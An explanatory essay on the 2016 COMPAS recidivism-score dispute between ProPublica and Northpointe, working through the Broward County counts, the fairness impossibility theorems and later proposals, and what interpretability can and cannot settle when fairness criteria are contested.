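# What interpretability can settle in disputes about AI when the criteria themselves are contested

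## The recidivism-score dispute and three kinds of disagreement

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model turns its inputs into its outputs. Part of its appeal is that understanding the mechanism can sometimes settle public arguments, such as whether a scoring program discriminates or whether a chatbot leans towards one political party. But two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is fair, because they judge fairness by different standards.

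The best-known example comes from American criminal justice and involves software much simpler than today's AI models. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that COMPAS, a widely used program for predicting who will commit another crime, was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, had reanalysed ProPublica's data and replied in July that the program was not biased. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers.

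### COMPAS and its uses

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores people for, among other things, their risk of recidivism, which means committing a new offence after an earlier one. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, traces the program to Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who had built a prisoner classification system for his jail in Michigan. They founded Northpointe in 1989 and sold it in 2011. Hamilton (2019) notes in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, a legal scholar's study of the dispute, that the company took the name equivant in January 2017.

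Defendants answer 137 questions, or staff fill in the answers from criminal records. Some questions concern family and friends, such as whether a parent ever went to jail. Others ask whether defendants agree with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal". No question asks about race. The software uses the answers to compute a set of scores from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. As Severson (2026) explains in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, the software converts a raw score into a decile by comparing it with a reference population, so an 8 is a rank and does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

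Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in 2008 to relieve a crowded jail without building another one. The sheriff's office used the scores to help find defendants who were low-risk enough to release before trial. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, and judges saw the scores when they decided on release. It is unclear how much the scores influenced them. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of these hearings, told the reporters that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

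Judges in Wisconsin considered the scores at sentencing. In 2013, Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, came to court with a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's scores, which were high for violence and medium for general recidivism. He rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without COMPAS. Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged the use of his scores at sentencing before the state supreme court.

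COMPAS is still widely used. Severson counts hundreds of jurisdictions, among them a New Mexico jail where staff use it within 72 hours of admission to decide how securely to house a person. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's corrections department gave recidivism scores to the vast majority of prisoners, using COMPAS among other tools, while telling the state that it used no high-risk automation. The state changed its answer a year later, and Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that its 2026 list names six high-risk systems in current use, including COMPAS.

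In 2016 Northpointe did not disclose how it turned answers into a score, so a defendant could not check which answers had raised his. The company gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which included education and employment, the day before the story was published, and withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Northpointe has since published which variables enter each risk scale, but according to Severson the weights remain secret.

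### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica analyzed COMPAS without the formula. It used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores, then looked up what happened to the people who were scored. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the steps. The sheriff's office provided scores for all 18,610 people it assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75 percent.

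The reporters then had to decide what counts as reoffending. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so they counted a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They also merged the medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

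The records covered the full two years for 7,214 people. The table gives the counts for black and white defendants, using the sheriff's racial classifications. The other 1,064 belonged to other groups.

| | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
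| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Both sides based their case on measures that can be computed from these eight counts. The *base rate* is the share of a whole group that reoffended. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the program had rated higher risk. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who did reoffend whom the program had rated low risk. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend.

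| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 ÷ (1,795 + 1,901) = 51.4% | 966 ÷ (1,488 + 966) = 39.4% | Northpointe, to explain the gap in error rates |
| False positive rate | 805 ÷ (990 + 805) = 44.8% | 349 ÷ (1,139 + 349) = 23.5% | ProPublica |
| False negative rate | 532 ÷ (532 + 1,369) = 28.0% | 461 ÷ (461 + 505) = 47.7% | ProPublica |
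| Positive predictive value | 1,369 ÷ (805 + 1,369) = 63.0% | 505 ÷ (349 + 505) = 59.1% | Northpointe |

*Machine Bias* focused on the score's errors. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had received a higher-risk score almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, the program had rated white defendants low risk far more often than black defendants. The article illustrated the pattern with two people. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle, scored 8 and faced no new charges over the next two years. Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions, scored 3 and later broke into a warehouse. Borden is a false positive and Prater a false negative. Two cases can't establish error rates, so the argument rests on the counts.

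The reporters also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome. They found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and record of reoffending. Northpointe called the regression misspecified, and researchers who later re-analysed the records also faulted it.

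ProPublica had also published the positive predictive values, 63 and 59 percent, and had described them as roughly the same, though this was less noticed at the time. Northpointe later based its defence on these figures.

### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer

Northpointe published a 37-page reply in July 2016. Its statisticians used ProPublica's dataset and did not dispute the main counts, but they objected to how ProPublica had analysed them. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's short version, argues mainly from base rates. It says that ProPublica chose statistics that do not account for the different rates at which black and white defendants reoffend, and that the "correct classification statistics" show no bias.

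The statistics the company considered correct were the predictive values, and Hamilton gives the ones it cited. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Among those with a low score, 65 percent of black defendants and 71 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. All four figures can be calculated from ProPublica's table (the last two are 990 ÷ 1,522 and 1,139 ÷ 1,600).

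Northpointe called false positive and false negative rates "model errors" and preferred what it called "target population errors", the share of people with a given label for whom the label turned out wrong. The higher-risk label was wrong for 805 of the 2,174 black defendants who received it (37 percent) and 349 of the 854 white defendants who received it (41 percent). ProPublica counted the same people but divided by the number of defendants in each group who did not reoffend. By that calculation, the program wrongly flagged black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

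There is a reason to use each denominator. Hamilton describes false positive and false negative rates as retrospective, because computing them requires knowing who reoffended, and predictive values as looking forward from the score. A judge at a hearing knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Northpointe therefore dismissed ProPublica's error figures as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It added that one should expect unequal error rates when an unbiased rule is applied to groups with different distributions of scores.

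ProPublica granted that last point in its answer later in July, but argued that it was incomplete because judges use the scores while defendants live with the mistakes. COMPAS had put 59 percent of black defendants in the higher-risk category, and 51 percent of black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician whom the reporters consulted, thought that the same system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

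Some of Northpointe's objections could be settled by checking the data. Northpointe objected that merging medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, because black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to receive a high score. Northpointe also found overlapping time intervals in one data file. ProPublica admitted the mistake, which affected four people out of 10,985 and did not change the results.

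Denominators are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them at least once. Its July answer states that 45 percent of black defendants with higher-risk scores were misclassified, but 45 percent is the share misclassified among black defendants who did not reoffend. Among black defendants with higher-risk scores, the share is 37 percent, which is the figure Northpointe would cite.

ProPublica made a related mistake in its technical response about the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a higher-risk label multiplies the odds that a person will reoffend. The ratio is 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its own table shows the reverse, with 59 percent of higher-scored white defendants reoffending against 63 percent of higher-scored black defendants.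 The label raises a white defendant's odds by a larger factor, but from a lower start. Among white defendants, 966 reoffended and 1,488 did not, which gives odds of 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 raises them to about 1.45. For black defendants, the odds start at 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 raises them to about 1.7.

ProPublica's standard, *error-rate balance*, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, and COMPAS clearly fails it. Northpointe's standard, *predictive parity*, a term it used in the title of its reply, requires equal positive predictive values. Northpointe took 63 and 59 percent as evidence that COMPAS meets this standard, which assumes that a four-point gap is small enough. A related standard, *calibration*, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. Several proofs show that when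 base rates differ between groups, no realistic score can have both error-rate balance and predictive parity. Northpointe therefore could not have tuned COMPAS to satisfy ProPublica without giving up predictive parity.

### Disputes about the model, the world and the criterion

Many critics of risk scores mainly wanted to see how they worked. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told Angwin and colleagues that courts should not allow risk assessments unless both parties see all the data that go into them. He was asking for *transparency*, which means access, from any source and by any means, to a system's formula, data or reasoning. *Interpretability* refers to methods for understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs.

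Access to a short formula gives a person most of what they need to understand it. The COMPAS scale for violent recidivism takes five inputs, and anyone who had the weights could work out how much each input added to a score. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can have all of them and still have no idea why the model answered as it did. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to explain such answers by tracing the network's internal computations. They test their explanations by intervening, for instance by switching off one component to see whether the output changes.

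Suppose that all of this worked perfectly. Give both sides of a quarrel every fact about the mechanism, and ask whether they still disagree.

If they stop, they had a *dispute about the model*, a disagreement about what a system computes or what its outputs depend on. COMPAS has produced several such disputes. In January 2018, an article in *Science Advances* described its risk model as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The full formula would show which description is correct.

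Other disagreements survive because they concern something the formula does not contain. ProPublica's table records arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, then part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing rather than behaviour. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study of a different risk tool, in which Canadian researchers raised this possibility about American data. This is a *dispute about the world*, a disagreement about facts outside the model. Studies of policing and crime could provide the evidence to settle it, but even a perfect understanding of COMPAS could not.

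The central dispute of 2016 was of a third kind, a *dispute about the criterion*, which remains when both sides accept the same facts because they judge by different standards. ProPublica and Northpointe drew opposite conclusions from the same table, ProPublica because of false positive rates and Northpointe because of predictive values. Publishing the model's weights would not change which cell of the table any defendant falls in. Better data on crime might change the counts, but it would not settle the dispute as long as the base rates still differed, because the two sides would still divide the counts by different totals.

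The test is a thought experiment about what the facts require of people, more than about how people react to them. Someone who learns that a score depends heavily on unemployment may drop a standard she held the day before, even though the facts do not require her to. The test also distinguishes two ways interpretability can fail to end an argument. Current methods may be too weak to uncover the facts, which further research may fix. Or people may have all the facts and still disagree, in which case better methods would not help.

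The mechanism matters more for some kinds of criteria than for others. An *outcome criterion* depends only on groups, predictions and results, not on how the predictions were made. Equal false positive rates are one example, and ProPublica could check them with public records while the formula stayed secret. Predictive parity is another, so both sides of the main dispute were arguing about properties that can be measured without examining the model's internals.

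A *process criterion* looks at how a decision was made, such as the rule that race must not influence the score. Interpretability is far more useful here, since two programs with identical tables could differ in whether they obey the rule. Leaving race off the questionnaire does not guarantee that a program obeys it, because another input may be a *proxy*, meaning that it carries information about another attribute, as a postcode can predict race. Brennan himself told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that may correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. Access to the weights would show exactly how much joblessness adds to a score, but not whether adding it counts as letting race influence the decision. A person who objects only to the direct use of race will say no, while one who also objects to proxies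 may say yes.

So applying a process criterion can still lead to a dispute about the criterion itself, and one controversy can contain all three kinds of dispute. "COMPAS is biased against black defendants" may mean that the formula gives heavy weight to proxies for race. It may mean that the arrest records behind the table overstate how often black defendants reoffend. Or it may mean that a system is unfair when its false alarms fall mostly on one group, however well its scores predict reoffending. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and only the claim about proxies depends on what is inside the program.

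## The theorems: why the fairness measures cannot all be equal

ProPublica and Northpointe computed their measures from the same eight counts, and those measures are mathematically related. A group's base rate, positive predictive value and false negative rate determine its false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates and an imperfect program has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both, their false positive rates must differ. Several researchers proved versions of this result in 2016, within months of the dispute.

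### The identity behind the Broward table

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation for programs that sort people into two categories, such as low and higher risk. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The program gives the higher-risk label to a share 1 − FNR of the people who reoffend, so

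true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN.

Among everyone with that label, a share PPV reoffends and a share 1 − PPV does not. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The Broward counts fit, as they must.

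| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,901 ÷ 1,795 = 1.059 | 805 ÷ 1,369 = 0.588 | 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 966 ÷ 1,488 = 0.649 | 349 ÷ 505 = 0.691 | 505 ÷ 966 = 0.523 | 23.5% |

The columns also show where the gap in false positive rates comes from. The rate for black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates (1.059 ÷ 0.649), 1.38 from the lower false negative rate for black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher predictive value, which reduces the gap. Northpointe was right that base rates matter a great deal here, but they do not account for the whole gap.

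Suppose both groups had the predictive value (61.35 percent) and false negative rate (37.4 percent) that COMPAS had over all 7,214 people in the data, including those who were neither black nor white. The false positive rate would then be 1.059 × 0.630 × 0.626 = 41.8 percent for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.630 × 0.626 = 25.6 percent for white defendants. The gap would shrink from 21 points to 16. Other shared values would change both rates, but the rate for black defendants would still be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants, because the base rates would still differ. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, shows a similar limit for calibrated scores: calibration is compatible with only one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates.

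Suppose the designer responds to ProPublica's complaint by lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to 23.5 percent while keeping their predictive value at 63 percent. Only the false negative rate in the identity can then change, and it has to rise from 28 to about 62 percent. The program would wrongly flag 421 black defendants, down from 805, and miss about 1,185 who went on to reoffend, up from 532. Error-rate balance would still fail, because the false negative rate for white defendants is 48 percent. This calculation shows which tables are possible but doesn't predict what a stricter cutoff would do, because in practice that would also change the predictive value.

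Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates could lead to unequal sentences. In one hypothetical, a court gives everyone rated high risk the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, black defendants' sentences then exceed white defendants' by an average of the length of the range times the gap in false positive rates. With a range of one year and ProPublica's cutoff, that is about two and a half months.

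### The same conflict for scores

A score carries more information than a two-way label, so one might hope that the conflict comes from the cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. In their setting a score is a probability, and they impose three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent reoffend.
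- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. COMPAS gives ranks from 1 to 10, but one can turn a rank into a probability by taking the share of people with that rank who reoffended.

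The proof is short. Because of calibration, the scores of the people in any one bin add up to the number of them who reoffend. Add up the bins, and the total score in a group equals the number of people in the group who reoffend, which is pN. Now let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. The total score is also (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives

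(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

This is a straight line, and the base rate alone determines its slope. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) has to lie on both groups' lines. Every such line passes through x = 0, y = 1, so two lines with different slopes meet only there. At that point everyone who will not reoffend has a score of 0 and everyone who will has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the conflict disappears.

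Suppose reoffenders in both groups average a score of 0.6. With Broward's base rates, calibration then requires an average score of 1.059 × 0.4 = 0.42 for black defendants who do not reoffend and 0.649 × 0.4 = 0.26 for white defendants who do not.

Neither exception applies to COMPAS. The base rates in the data differ by 12 points, and prediction is far from perfect. Northpointe's own analysis put the program's AUC at about 0.7 (Raghavan 2024, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, and random guessing would give 0.5.

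The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are computed. It holds even if the designer knows exactly how often people with each combination of features reoffend, so more records of the same kind would not remove the conflict. It applies whether or not the method uses race. It also applies to a judge who estimates risk without software, so a court that stopped using COMPAS would still face the conflict if its judges went on predicting who will reoffend. The same result holds outside criminal justice. If more women than men carry a disease, for example, the theorem applies to any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier.

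### Models with the same table

All the measures in these proofs depend only on the *joint distribution* of group, prediction and outcome, that is, on how often each combination of the three occurs. Two very different programs could both produce the Broward table. One might add points for youth and earlier arrests, while the other might be a neural network that reads the whole questionnaire and infers the defendant's race along the way. Both would have the same false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values. Anyone who judges by these measures alone must therefore give both programs the same verdict, whatever interpretability reveals about how they work.

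Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, rely on the fact that the fairness measures don't depend on how a model selects people. They look for a set of people in a dataset whose selection would satisfy several fairness measures at once. If they find one, they conclude that a suitable model exists, since some function could select exactly those people, for instance by looking up their row numbers. Such a function uses nothing about the people it selects, but it scores the same on the measures as any other model that selects them.

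Understanding the internals still helps predict tables that nobody has yet counted. In a county where police make more arrests for minor offences, the program that adds up arrests might give very different results from the network, and someone who knew how both worked could predict this.

### Accepting small differences

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the three conditions need to hold only within a proportional error ε. The base rates must then be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect, within a margin that shrinks to zero along with ε. But this margin is wide. When ε is 5 percent, it is about 0.32, so the theorem places no limit on groups whose base rates differ by 12 points. The bound excludes a gap like Broward's only once ε falls to a little over 1 percent.

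Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that are possible for two groups, on a grid with steps of one percentage point. If the measures must be exactly equal across the groups, solutions exist only where the base rates are equal. Allowing a difference of up to 10 points increased the number of solutions from 3,640 to 199,314. They then searched five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census surveys. In 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, they found at least one selection of people that satisfied all three measures within a small margin. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50 percent. For long travel times to work in New York, where the rates for racial groups differed by up to 21 points, solutions existed when between 5 and 55 percent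 of people were selected. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27 percent among rural students and 9 percent among urban ones, there were none. As a rough guide, they suggest a margin of 5 points is workable for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes up to 20.

Broward falls in that range, and the identity allows a table with every gap just under five points. The predictive values could be 64 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, the false negative rates 50.3 and 45.3 percent, and the false positive rates 29.6 and 24.7 percent. The results for white defendants would hardly change, but the program would miss about 956 black defendants who went on to reoffend, up from 532. Missing many fewer at those predictive values would push one of the gaps past five points.

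Bell and colleagues show that these models exist but leave open how to find them. Their search used the actual outcomes, which a model does not have when it makes predictions. Results from training are less encouraging. In *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, Hertweck and Räz (2021) trained models, on ProPublica's data among others, with a penalty for how far they fell short of a given criterion. Pushing a model towards calibration did not bring its error rates closer together, nor did pushing it towards equal error rates improve its calibration.

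Using tolerances also adds a decision to the criterion, because someone has to choose how large a difference is acceptable. A difference of the same size can matter more or less to a defendant, depending on what the label leads to.

### Separate conditions on scores and decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep exact equality but apply the two conditions at different stages. They require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on those scores to have equal error rates. The earlier theorems do not rule this out, because they impose both conditions on a single output, either the score or the label.

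A Broward example shows how calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Suppose a program could achieve the white group's error rates, 23.5 and 47.7 percent, in both groups. Because the base rates differ, 70 percent of the black defendants it flagged would reoffend, compared with 59 percent of the white defendants. Among those it did not flag, the figures would be 40 and 29 percent. If the program reports these four percentages as its scores, the scores are calibrated, since each is the true reoffending rate for the people who receive it. A judge who detains everyone above 50 percent, without considering race, will then make decisions with equal error rates for both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this kind of construction works whenever, in each group, the reoffending rate is at or above the cutoff among flagged people and below it among the rest.

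Whether a program can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates across groups depends on how informative its data are, and there is an exact test for this. The COMPAS data pass the test, and adjusting the scores removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

The adjustment takes account of the defendant's group and moves some people's scores at random. Two people with identical answers could therefore receive different scores because of their race or a random draw, which many would reject under a process criterion. The adjustment also relies on decision-makers to apply one fixed cutoff. Raghavan doubts that this is always acceptable, since it leaves the human with nothing to do but apply a threshold.

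More importantly for the 2016 dispute, Reich and Vijaykumar point out that the predictive values remain unequal. In the example they are 70 and 59 percent, a much wider gap than Northpointe had to defend. A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity. If one group has more people with scores of 9 and 10, the people above the cutoff in that group will reoffend more often, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) starts from equal predictive values, the criterion Northpointe defended. It gives a method for turning calibrated scores into the most accurate labels that have equal predictive values, and for finding which of these labels come closest to equal error rates. The method also uses group membership and some randomness, and the error rates may still differ between groups.

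A program can also pass difficult cases to a human. It could keep a set of cases in which the base rates are equal, and then satisfy all the conditions on those. Raghavan describes several models of this kind. But the theorem also applies to human decisions, so the combined process of program and human still faces the conflict.

### Behaviour that responds to the rule

The proofs treat base rates as given, but people may change their behavior when they know how a system will classify them and what will follow. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models this response. In its model, individuals choose whether to comply with a rule, and the designer controls both the classifier and its *stakes*, such as the size of a fine or the length of a sentence.

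In their solution, the designer first adds randomness to the classifications until the error rates are the same in both groups, then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the two groups' tables are proportionally identical, so predictive parity holds.

The drawback is that the same classification may have different consequences for members of different groups. In the Broward case, a higher-risk label might mean a higher bail for one race than for the other. Penn and Patty acknowledge that this is a new form of unequal treatment and compare it with accepted practices such as fines that rise with income. They also prove that equal stakes are compatible with both statistical criteria in a broad range of circumstances, but not all.

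The approach works only if incentives can change the outcome that the system records. If part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from how police make arrests, changing what defendants stand to lose would not directly remove that part. A designer could try to offset it by inducing unequal behaviour, but that would hardly be fair. Whether the approach suits a particular court therefore depends on how much of the recorded difference comes from policing, which is disputed.

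### A fixed total to divide

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an equation for how large the violations have to be when some violation is unavoidable. A weighted sum of the gaps between groups in predictive values and in error rates equals the model's error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the outcomes. They call this product the "total unfairness budget".

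Applying their equation to the COMPAS labels means replacing each label with the share of people given that label who reoffended. Among black and white defendants together, that share is 61.9 percent for higher risk and 31.8 percent for low risk. The average squared difference between these shares and the outcomes, counted as 1 for reoffending and 0 for not, is 0.2262. Black defendants make up 66.3 percent of those who reoffended and 54.7 percent of those who did not, a difference of 0.1163. The total is therefore 0.2262 × 0.1163 = 0.0263, and it divides as follows.

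| Gap between black and white defendants | Size of gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending among people rated higher risk | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Reoffending among people rated low risk | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Higher-risk labels among people who reoffended | 0.197 | 0.031 | 0.0062 |
| Higher-risk labels among people who did not reoffend | 0.214 | 0.040 | 0.0085 |

The weights depend on how common each label or outcome is and how evenly the two groups are mixed within it. The weights for the error rates also depend on how well the labels separate people who reoffend from people who do not. With these weights, 44 percent of the total comes from the predictive values that Northpointe presented as evidence of fairness, mostly from the low-risk label. The weights are a result of the algebra and have no moral authority, so a person who cares only about false alarms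 has no reason to adopt them.

A fairness method that leaves the model's squared error unchanged can only redistribute the total among the rows. One that makes the model less accurate increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to COMPAS data, the methods tended to reduce one kind of gap, enlarge another and raise the total. Greater accuracy lowers the total, so interpretability could help indirectly if studying a model's internals helped developers improve its predictions. The conflict would then be smaller, but the two sides would still disagree about how to divide the remaining total.

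The equation assumes that the scores are right on average for the population as a whole. It also adds positive and negative gaps together, so a gap that disadvantages one group can cancel a gap that disadvantages the other, and the total can be small even when the individual gaps are large.

The conflict can disappear if the outcome has more than two values. In an example from the same paper, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is above one half. It predicts 0.75 for those people and 0.25 for the rest. One group makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Calibration and balance then both hold, although the groups have different average outcomes and the predictions are imperfect. Real data would rarely be this tidy, but the example shows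 that the impossibility depends partly on recording the outcome as a yes or a no, as ProPublica and Northpointe both did.

### Longer lists of criteria

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list of criteria, however well chosen, can certify a model as fair in every respect. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction and holds when that length is zero. A finite list checks only finitely many directions. If every criterion on the list holds and the groups' data still differ, the arrow points in a direction the list does not check, and a criterion that measures that direction will fail. This happens even when the base rates are equal.

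The result depends on a very broad notion of a criterion. Any numerical feature whose average differs between the groups can count as a violation, even one that nobody would think relevant to fairness. The theorem guarantees that some difference remains, but not that anyone has a reason to object to it. A person who believes that fairness requires only three specific equalities can check just those three. The theorem is more of a problem for a developer who claims that passing a checklist proves no complaint about unequal treatment could be justified.

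### What the theorems do not show

The theorems prove that a program cannot meet certain conditions together, but fairness may not require all of those conditions. One of the two criteria may be the right one, so the theorems don't prove that fairness is impossible or that both sides in 2016 were wrong.

Someone who thinks only predictive parity matters can accept every proof and regard the unequal false positive rates as a harmless result of different base rates, while someone who thinks only error-rate balance matters can accept the same proofs and conclude that Northpointe equalised the wrong thing. Some of ProPublica's reporters took roughly the second position after the theorems appeared. According to Raghavan, they replied that designers could reduce the disparities in error rates by focusing on the fairness of outcomes, so prioritising calibration was a choice.

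Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend how to handle conflicts between definitions of fairness. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Using the identity to judge whether COMPAS is fair requires a further premise about which people a risk score has to treat alike: those who receive the same label, or those who go on to behave in the same way.

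## Arguments over which fairness measure is right

The rule of treating like cases alike doesn't settle which people count as alike. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out. Surveys can show which measure the public prefers, but a majority can be wrong about fairness. Since 2016, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to establish through argument which measure is right.

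### A fair predictor that fails ten criteria

If a plainly fair predictor fails to meet a fairness criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. The fairness of real predictors is too controversial for this test, so Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, invents one that predicts coin flips.

Each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its exact chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. The predictor reads the label on a person's coin, reports that number as the risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method has higher expected accuracy.

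In Hedden's example, each room holds 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads (9 + 1 in room A, 6 + 4 in room B). The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not apply, but the two rooms still differ on every line of this table.

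| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
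| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Researchers have proposed each of these ten equalities as a condition of fairness. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration holds. Among people with a score of 0.75, 75 percent get heads, and the other scores match the rates of heads in the same way. ProPublica's measures fail, and so does Northpointe's, because the positive predictive values differ by 15 points. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, which makes them harder to predict.

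Nothing about this predictor is hidden, so the example tests the criteria under full transparency. It also shows how transparency can help. Someone who saw only the table might well suspect that the predictor was biased against one of the rooms. They can dismiss that suspicion once they know that the predictor reads the label, that the label is the right thing to read, and that the label is not a proxy for the room. In this example, a judgment about process conflicts with ten criteria about outcomes, and most people side with the judgment about process. Someone who holds that fairness is simply equal error rates could keep that view, but would then have to say that the predictor wrongs the people in room B.

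Calibration survives Hedden's example, and he also gives a direct argument for it. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to different chances in the two rooms, anyone using the score would have to interpret it differently depending on the room, which looks like treating people differently because of their group.

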